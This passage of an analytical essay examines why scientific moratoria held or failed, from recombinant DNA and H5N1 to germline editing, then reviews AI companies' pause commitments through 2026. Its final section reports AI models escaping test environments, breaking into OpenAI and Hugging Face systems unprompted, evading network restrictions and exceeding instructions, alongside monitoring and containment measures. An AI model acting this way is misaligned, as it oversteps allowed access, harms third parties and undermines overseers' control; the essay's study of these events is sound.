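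Other research on penalties is mixed. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that penalties between players did not raise cooperation in its version of the shared resource game, whereas non-binding agreements did. But *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, which pooled 187 results from a wider range of games, found that punishment increased cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average. Punishment worked better when the same people kept playing together.

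The evidence on communication is more consistent. David Sally's 1995 analysis of 35 years of experiments found that letting people communicate significantly increased cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 results and found a large average effect of about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. These results are more encouraging for moratoria that scientists discuss in person, as at Asilomar, than for those proposed in a journal letter.

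### Promises when the breach is invisible

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment that comes closer to a promise nobody can check. Participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played once, in anonymous pairs. Player A could opt out, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times in six. A player A who got nothing could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled the die and lost.

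Without messages, 44% of the B players chose to roll the die, compared with 67% when B could first send A a written note. In a second version that paid $7 for opting out, which made trust less attractive, allowing notes raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the B players whose notes contained a promise or statement of intent rolled, compared with 33% of those who sent another kind of note or none. Some of that gap must reflect who chose to promise, but selection cannot explain why the overall rate rose when notes were possible.

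In the payoff model, breaking a promise gained B $4, and anonymity made both d and L roughly zero. The model therefore predicts that everyone would cheat, but only about a fifth of those who promised did, so the calculation has to include something like conscience.

Charness and Dufwenberg propose that people feel guilty about disappointing others. If τ is B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling, and γ is B's sensitivity to guilt, then cheating is worth 14 − 10γτ to B, who will roll if that is less than 10. A promise raises A's expectations, which makes cheating feel worse. In every version of the experiment, B players who rolled gave higher estimates of A's expectations than B players who cheated.

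Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, ran an experiment to test whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others' expectations, or simply because they prefer to keep their promises. He concluded that they prefer to keep them. The difference matters for a moratorium that everyone expects to fail. If guilt depends on other people's expectations, it gives people little reason to keep such a promise, but someone who dislikes breaking promises would still keep it.

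Concern about what the experimenters might think does not seem to be the reason either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove that concern, and found results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Who sent the message also mattered. When A wrote to B instead, 39% of the B players rolled, no better than without messages, so being asked to behave well had no detectable effect. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was such a request to everyone who had not signed it.

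A 79% rate of promise-keeping is high for strangers with no reason to fear exposure, but it is far too low if a single breach is enough to do the damage. If five people each kept their word at that rate, independently of one another, all five would keep it only about 31% of the time.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether a shared danger can get people to keep an agreement. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty chips for a common fund, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

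Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. The researchers told some groups both the threshold and the loss. For other groups, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200 chips, or both were random. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the students had paid.

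When the threshold was certain, groups avoided the disaster in 18 of 20 games, and 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the disaster. Students in those groups proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than students who knew the threshold, about 16 chips each, but contributed only about 8. About four in five gave less than they had pledged.

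The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold, a student whose nine partners each buy 15 chips can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. With an uncertain threshold, each chip the group buys above 100 cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group gains €2 from the same chip, so the students again face a prisoner's dilemma.

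Each of the two failures with a known threshold happened because one person contributed far less than he or she had pledged. Two defectors among 200 people is a rate of 1%. At that rate, by the earlier formula, groups of ten should succeed about 90% of the time, as they did.

Cooperation may survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain amount of uncertainty and fail above it, and their results strongly supported this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

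A moratorium can avoid some of this difficulty by prohibiting a specific act, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Each participant then knows what the promise requires, even if the danger is uncertain. A promise to go more slowly is harder to keep in this respect, because nobody knows how slowly they must go.

### From students to scientists and companies

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, argues that higher stakes do not appear to change the broad results. She cites an Indonesian study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The sums were worth up to three months' wages, and 56% of proposers offered between 40% and 50%. But they may have made generous offers only to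 avoid rejection, so the study is weak evidence about whether people keep promises in private when they would gain by breaking them.

The shared-resource experiments suggest that cooperation weakens as temptation grows. Groups that talked before every round earned 99% of the maximum when each member had 10 tokens, but only 73% when each had 25. Relative to what people have, the potential gains from a scientific breakthrough are much larger than the gains in these experiments, so it would be unwise to apply the laboratory percentages to scientific moratoria. The directions of the effects are more credible, particularly the benefit of talking face to face, which many experiments have found.

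Promises between scientists should be stronger than those between anonymous students in an experiment, because scientists know one another, expect to meet again and have reputations to lose. The experimental results apply less well to competing companies. Ostrom notes that the assumption of pure self-interest predicts behaviour badly in experiments on shared goods but well in auctions and competitive markets, where behaviour comes close to the prediction within about five rounds.

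The experiments on promises also involved individuals acting on their own behalf. In a company, the executive who made a promise may have left by the time a successor considers breaking it, and the successor may feel a stronger duty to colleagues and shareholders than to a rival firm. The successor might then feel guiltier about keeping the promise than about breaking it. None of these experiments tested that situation.

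## Which explanations the cases support

The histories suggest seven main reasons scientists kept or broke these promises. Most episodes fit several reasons, so the useful cases are those where one condition was present and another was missing. Many entries in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Case | Who could break it | Clarity of the line | Length and end condition | Cost of waiting | Need to publish in order to gain | Gatekeepers | Threat of regulation | Outcome |
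|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Perhaps ten laboratories, with dozens close behind | Good: two types of experiment | Seven months, until a conference | Months lost in a fast field | High | British and French funders imposed it; NIH sympathetic | Feared, more so by the end | Probably held |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1976 | About 50 US laboratories by 1978 | Detailed but confusing | No end date; loosened from 1978 | New facilities, paperwork, lost races | High in universities, lower in firms | NIH and local committees | High in 1977 | Three known breaches |
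| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Four or five groups | Fair | 60 days, extended to a year | A year's experiments for a few groups | High | NIH; Dutch permit allowed the work | Feared | Very probably held |
| Germline norm, 2015–18 | Unknown, probably many | Clear act, disputed conditions | None; until safe and widely accepted | Losing the chance to be first | High for fame, low for a discreet clinic | Weak hospital ethics committee | Chinese ban without a penalty | Broken |
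| Fission secrecy plan, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Good | No fixed end | Credit and funding | Publishing was itself the breach | Journals willing to help | Slight | Never agreed |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American physicists | Good: a committee decided | No fixed end; later printing promised | Delayed credit | Publishing was itself the breach | Journal editors | Slight; the war mattered more | Held |
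| Mirror life, from 2024 | Nobody yet | Clear for bacteria, disputed for ribosomes | None, unless research shows it is safe | Abandoned plans, few lost products | Probably high | Several funders refuse | Growing | Untested |

The evidence is thinner than the table's seven rows suggest. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and knew of only one earlier American example, the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. The cases also aren't independent. The flu researchers partly copied the 1974 pause, and two of its organisers, Berg and Baltimore, helped run the 2015 summit on gene editing.

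### Small communities

A promise may hold because few people are able to break it and they all know one another. The bird flu pause is the best example, since the heads of two of the four or five active groups had organised it. The astronomer Martin Rees, cited in Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), suspects that the small size of the field also made agreement easier in the 1970s. He thinks fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make it harder now. Social pressure was strong at Asilomar, where Cohen felt that people with contrary views were afraid to speak.

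He Jiankui also belonged to a fairly close-knit field. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what he was doing, and BioEdge notes that some Western scientists had collaborated with him. They were used to keeping a colleague's unpublished plans private, and this protected him. The physicists of 1939 were also few and well connected, but a single refusal from Paris ended their plan.

Whether a moratorium holds seems to depend on how many people could do the work and whether all of them have agreed to stop. Agreement is easier to reach among researchers who know each other, but those ties may also delay the exposure of a violation. The number of people able to do the work can also change quickly. Berg told Grace that better enzymes had turned a demanding procedure into what could "literally be a high school science experiment", so the 1974 moratorium could not have depended for long on the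 restraint of a handful of laboratories.

A community's disapproval also has little force on people outside it. In a post for Stanford Law School, Greely recalls that mainstream scientists denounced human cloning, but two doctors and a project linked to a religious sect claimed to have attempted it. He sees no good reason to believe that any of them succeeded. Technical difficulty may have done more than the norm to prevent cloned babies.

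### Clear limits

Scientists can only keep a promise if they can tell what it forbids. Baltimore explained, in an interview that Grace reprints, that the two types of experiment Berg's committee chose to defer were "obvious enough that people would accept them" without much thought. The arguments about ordinary animal DNA were vaguer, and including them would have made the statement harder to accept. The committee therefore kept the moratorium's scope clear partly by leaving out work that worried it.

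He Jiankui went ahead with his experiment even though the Chinese guidelines clearly prohibited it, so a clear rule was not enough to ensure compliance. Nor was one necessary, since the flu researchers kept a promise whose main clause depended on how an altered virus would behave, which they could not be sure of in advance.

A clear rule probably prevents accidental breaches and makes deliberate ones harder to excuse. In the San Francisco insulin case, a simpler rule might have prevented Ullrich's initial mistake, but not his group's decision to carry on after discovering it.

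### A short wait with a believable end

The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months and ended with a conference, so anyone tempted to break it could see there was little to gain. It had no known breaches, while the later guidelines, which had no end date, had three in roughly their first fifty months. Even so, scientists may have been no more likely to comply during the pause than afterwards. At the guidelines' breach rate, there would have been about a 66% chance of no breaches in seven months, and the field was smaller in 1974, which makes a clean record even less surprising.

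The bird flu case counts against the view that a moratorium must be short to hold. That pause lasted about six times its original 60 days. By October 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Experts ponder H5N1 research moratorium issues*, it had lasted eight months "without a clear end in sight". There is still no evidence that anyone broke it. Perhaps it held because participants kept expecting it to end soon. A researcher who expects to restart in the spring has less reason to cheat than one who expects to wait ten years, even if both end up waiting a year.

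Doudna declined to join the 2019 call for a moratorium on germline editing. She told BioCentury that a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no pathway towards responsible use. The first complaint is odd, because the call suggested five years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. The second is stronger, because researchers who know when a pause will expire may still not know what they must do to make the work acceptable by then.

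*Trust in Science* explains why that can be difficult. It argues that researchers can safely lift a precautionary ban only if they can study the danger without creating it. It gives the example of the old ban on using electronic devices during take-off and landing, which airlines could relax partly because manufacturers had tested for interference on the ground, with no passengers aboard. At Asilomar, containment gave biologists a similar way to study the risks of recombinant DNA. The article argues that this strategy does not transfer to germline editing. That seems right, because although laboratory work can reduce the uncertainty, the final test of an edited embryo requires letting it develop into a person.

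A believable way for a moratorium to end therefore probably matters more than a short duration. The evidence is thin, because no case combines a long, fixed term with a strong temptation to cheat.

### Gatekeepers

Perhaps these promises held because funders, editors and regulators backed them. Recombinant DNA research had one dominant funder. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of the money for research at the time, and that two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, followed its rules. Breit's committee worked through journal editors. Rebrikov, who openly rejected the germline norm, did not proceed without permission from the Russian authorities.

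Funders in Britain and France in effect made the 1974 moratorium compulsory, so Grace is only partly right that it was universally observed without enforcement. Fouchier's case shows more clearly that gatekeepers are not always necessary, because he also held back the part of his work that no gatekeeper was stopping. He still depended on the NIH for the rest of his work, however.

Gatekeepers also have to object to the work before they will stop it. The NIH paid for both ferret studies, and the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *A prudent moratorium on editing our genes* argues that several rounds of peer review essentially failed to question whether the research was beneficial or appropriate. In Shenzhen, the appearance of ethics approval did harm because it reassured Porteus, who might otherwise have raised the alarm.

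A determined researcher may also get around legal restrictions. By 2019 more than 30 countries prohibited germline editing in some form, and American law barred the NIH from funding its clinical use, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The American funding rule did not constrain a scientist in Shenzhen. Kaan and colleagues conclude that none of the proposed controls on germline editing would work alone, partly because countries differ in their aims and enforcement.

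The gatekeeper explanation still fits the cases best of the seven. In every case in the table where people kept a promise despite real temptation, some body outside the laboratory controlled money or publication and supported the restraint. These cases are therefore weaker examples of voluntary restraint, since many of the people who kept their promises could have lost their funding by breaking them.

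### Fear of the hazard

Fear clearly leads scientists to start pauses. Janet Mertz, Berg's student, gave up a promising thesis project in 1971 because she did not want to be responsible for a disaster, even if the chance of one was only one in 10³⁰. The biologists who warned about mirror life were frightened by their own conclusions, and some abandoned work they had planned for years.

The cases give less support to the idea that fear keeps pauses going. The flu researchers thought the public alarm was exaggerated and still stopped for a year. Even in 1974 the worry was mild. Berg told Grace that members of his committee believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, though none could say it was zero.

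Fear also tends to be weakest in the people whose restraint matters most. Berg was struck by how often scientists saw the dangers of other people's experiments but not of their own. Pollack, whose phone call started the affair, admitted that he was free to worry because he did not need the technique. He thought he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had been using it. He Jiankui likewise warned others against editing babies too early, then did so himself.

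### Fear of outside regulation

Scientists may also restrain themselves so that legislators don't do it for them. Fouchier acknowledged this motive in 2012. An organiser of the Asilomar meeting later called the lawyers' evening its turning point. Four non-scientists had the task of warning participants how severe the sanctions could be if an escaped organism caused harm, and one of them wrote the essay that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, was disturbed that his colleagues seemed more worried about being sued than about hurting anyone.

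The lawyers spoke on the last night before the vote, when scientists had already been observing the pause for seven months. Their warnings help explain why the meeting agreed on rules, but they cannot explain why laboratories had kept to the pause.

The San Francisco case is stronger evidence against the explanation that the threat of legislation made scientists comply. The insulin group there broke the guidelines in early 1977, when most people in Washington expected a law on recombinant DNA. The threat did not prevent the breach, and it gave those who knew about the breach a reason to keep quiet. A law would have burdened the whole field, but only the group stood to gain from being first. As long as the breach stayed hidden, it would not make a law any more likely.

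A threat that falls on whoever is responsible should work better, because a firm that would lose its own building has more to fear than one that would share the burden of a new law with all its competitors. Berg told Grace that he had never worried about companies, because their laboratories stood among ordinary neighbours who would have picketed them if they had ignored the guidelines. His reasoning is sound, but he may have been too confident, since only about half of the companies doing this research had registered a safety committee with the NIH.

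### Publication, and the difference between exposure and deterrence

Fredrickson describes priority of discovery as "the paramount personal reward" of research, and says one can usually count on scientists to make their discoveries known. On this view, scientists keep to a pause because they could not claim credit for work done during it without revealing that they had broken it. This explanation fits the flu researchers well, since making an airborne virus they could never mention would have done little for their careers.

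Scientists have to disclose a result to get credit for it, but they can often conceal when or how they obtained it. According to the judge in the patent case, the insulin group did this by attributing its data to a certified plasmid.

He Jiankui's case is a more serious problem for the theory, because the publicity that exposed his breach was also his reward for it.

Two questions are easy to confuse here. One is whether a breach will come to light, and the other is whether the prospect of that will stop anyone. The cases came apart in several ways:

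- **Exposure with no penalty.** Joliot's group published in 1939 and every rival saw it at once, but the rivals had no way to make him regret it.
- **A penalty that the person hoped to avoid.** Cline denied his gene therapy experiment when an NIH bioethicist telephoned, so he evidently expected trouble if the truth came out. He went ahead anyway.
- **A penalty that the person did not expect.** He Jiankui expected acclaim, not the loss of his career and freedom, and guidelines that set no punishment did little to correct him in advance.

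A penalty deters people only if they think it likely before they act. He Jiankui's prison sentence came too late to influence him. It may well influence others, but only if they value what he lost. Ridicule from scientists is a weak penalty for groups that don't need scientists' respect, such as Clonaid, a cloning project linked to a sect. Clonaid announced several cloned babies and never allowed anyone to test them.

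### Whether the pauses asked for very little

The most serious alternative to all seven explanations is that these pauses held because researchers gave up almost nothing by observing them. If so, the pauses restrained researchers very little, just as whaling quotas did little to restrain the industry when they were set at what it wanted to catch.

The cases give this explanation considerable support. Berg's committee deliberately chose experiments that people would agree to defer. Cohen and Boyer had already published their main results, and Stanford could still apply for its patent. Most of the 39 flu researchers had no relevant experiments under way, and the two laboratories with the most to lose still published their disputed papers in full during the pause. George Church told Grace that the rules after Asilomar were "not very hard" to follow.

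But a few people did give something up. Curtiss stopped plasmid experiments he had already begun. Watson remembered being depressed at Asilomar because he couldn't see when his laboratory would be able to start, and it was delayed a couple of years. During that time, he said, "I just thought about regulations, not about science." Watson was a bitter critic of the rules, so he had reason to stress the burden they imposed, but his account is still some evidence that there was one. A scientist quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project essay admired the "self denial" of colleagues who faced a "strong intellectual temptation" to continue.

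The speed with which work resumed is the best available measure of temptation. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks of the end of the flu pause. In October 2012 Fouchier and colleagues had already named four kinds of experiment they wanted to do:

1. find more mutations that help H5N1 adapt to mammals;
2. see how easily different strains make the change;
3. work out how the virus spreads and causes disease;
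4. test transmission in other species, such as guinea pigs.

Scientists rarely publish such a list for work they have lost interest in. The Harbin team then published its guinea pig results in May 2013, so the waiting researchers had competitors.

The recombinant DNA case is harder to interpret because restrictions replaced the pause. Some experiments stayed off limits after February 1975, and according to Fredrickson, nobody substantively relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978. Even so, many scientists evidently wanted to do this research, since the technique had spread from a handful of laboratories to about fifty in the United States by then.

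The objection therefore seems about half right. Most people who supported the pauses gave up almost nothing, while a few gave up quite a lot for a short time. The pauses changed behavior more than the whaling quotas did, and they are evidence that scientists will delay valuable work by several months or a year. But none of the cases clearly shows people giving up a large and immediate gain for many years because of a promise alone. Where restraint lasted longer, a funder or a law usually supported it, or the work was not yet possible.

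### Where theory and experiments fit

The historical cases are consistent with the laboratory finding that talking helps people cooperate. Scientists planned all the main agreements at meetings or through personal contacts, and Berg's group presented its idea at two conferences before publishing the letter. The cases also fit the theoretical prediction that one unwilling participant can wreck an agreement, as Joliot did in 1939. He Jiankui's behaviour fits the payoff model from the previous section.

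The experiments and the historical cases disagree in at least three places. In the trust experiments, asking someone else to behave well had no detectable effect, yet biologists who had promised nothing seem to have complied with the 1974 letter. The experiments show that a request alone is weak, but the letter soon had more behind it, because the biologists, unlike the students in the experiments, had colleagues, reputations and funders to think about.

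The student experiments and the Asilomar case also conflict on uncertainty. The groups of students failed when they did not know where the danger began, but nobody at Asilomar knew that either, and the moratorium held. This is probably because the biologists had a list of experiments to avoid, while the students had to decide how much to contribute, though none of the student experiments in the previous section tested this explanation directly.

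Shared fear also matters less in the histories than in theory. The assurance game depends on it, but the flu researchers mostly held back without it. Their funders and reputations gave them another reason to hold back, which the simple game leaves out.

### The conditions ranked

The ranking below is based on how often each condition was present when a moratorium held and how well it holds up against the case that fits it least. The conditions tend to occur together, so one well-documented new case could change the order.

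1. **A gatekeeper that opposes the work and is hard to avoid.** Confidence is fairly high. It restrained people who disagreed with the rule, and most of its failures involved gatekeepers who approved the work or whom researchers could get round.
2. **Few people able to do the work, all of whom have agreed.** Confidence is moderate to high. The arithmetic is strong, and both the flu pause and the failure of 1939 fit it.
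3. **Likely exposure, with a penalty that the person expects in advance.** Confidence is moderate. Theory supports it well, but the histories seldom reveal what people expected.
4. **A modest sacrifice and a believable end.** Confidence is moderate. Both successful research pauses had these, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.
5. **A clear line around a specific act.** Confidence is moderate that this prevents mistakes and low that it stops deliberate breaches.
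6. **Fear of outside regulation.** Confidence is low. It encourages a field to adopt rules, but it can also encourage people to hide breaches.
7. **Shared fear of the hazard.** Confidence is low that this keeps a promise going, though it is often what leads scientists to make one.

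## What AI companies have promised and done

Most of the evidence so far concerns academic scientists. The companies that train the most advanced AI models have made promises about pausing since 2023, and in 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work.

### The 2023 letter and the conditional promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

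Like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the 2023 letter appealed to everyone who could do the work. Cohen and Boyer, who had just made the DNA technique work, signed the 1974 letter. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 one, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time.

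Companies preferred to promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. That December, OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework, under which it would stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

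OpenAI and Anthropic both later gave themselves more discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk when a model reaches the "Critical" threshold during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. But the revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

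Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. It promised instead to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy.

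### July and August 2026

In July 2026, models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could restart.

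The same month, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

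The employees did not ask for a pause or promise one. They argued that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow everyone down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI soon did stop some of its training alone, but only briefly and to repair its defences.

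On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This is the clearest case of a company acting on a promise it had written down in advance. But OpenAI made the finding itself, so outsiders could not have known the rule applied if the company had not announced it.

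On 18 August, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.) The largest planned run was still on hold while researchers trained on a smaller scale and looked for evidence that the safeguards worked.

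OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and to monitor more of its training. It now expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a total. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

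Outsiders had little evidence besides this statement. OpenAI did not give the dates of the two-week pause, which it announced in the past tense. The delay to Astra was also short. The model was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the company had said it would slow down.

Anthropic also had incidents. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests in July and August and disclosed three escapes. The company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning setups and paused non-essential training. Two of the companies whose systems Claude models had entered did not notice until Anthropic told them. If companies can miss a break-in to their own computers, outsiders are unlikely to know whether Anthropic has stopped a training run.

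### Amodei's essay and the endorsements

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed at a staff meeting the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The article also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training, if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

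Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI development since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of models with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became that powerful could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

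His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

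Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's one immediate commitment would help others verify a slowdown but did not require the company to slow down by any particular amount.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the endorsements came within nine hours. Musk, whose AI company was now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

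All three men expressed agreement, but none named any work that his company would stop as a result. Their statements made it a little easier for each company to believe that its rivals might cooperate. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, the campaign was either a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election stunt. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman said pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

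### OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look up information in an isolated environment found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. The company considered this less serious than the earlier incidents, but it abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with stronger measures against such behaviour.

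OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with internal work in which the models used tools. ChatGPT and the company's other services kept running as usual. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, calls this OpenAI's second halt in three months. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

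The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. It did not name an outside body that had to agree or a test that the new safeguards had to pass, so it was the sole judge of whether it had met the condition for ending the pause.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, while its training was paused. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and it resumed its own training three days later.

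OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public learned of the pause five days after it began, but OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it the next day, so readers could have believed the pause was still in force for three weeks after it ended. The delay did little harm here because no rival had agreed to hold back for as long as OpenAI did. In a joint pause, a company that restarted and told nobody for three weeks would have gained a three-week lead.

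OpenAI did substantial work on containment. It moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

OpenAI later said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause probably did set the company back, since it left OpenAI's most advanced training idle for eleven days during a close race. But OpenAI has not said how much computing time it lost or which releases the pause delayed, so outsiders cannot judge how large the sacrifice was.

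On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders can confirm a delayed release more easily than a training pause, because customers can see that the model is not on sale. But the company can still use the model internally. By November OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market.

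### The White House accord of 29 September

The day after that delay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they agreed that developers should establish:

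- **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, covering biological, chemical and hacking risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
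- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from all of the above and see that problems are dealt with.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord is about a page long. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already followed several of the practices, and quotes their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

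None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or specifies when it must stop. The accord is a set of shared safety practices, much closer to the recombinant DNA guidelines than to the pause that came before them. It is weaker than those guidelines in one respect, because the NIH could withhold grants but nobody can impose a penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. A few days earlier, he had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

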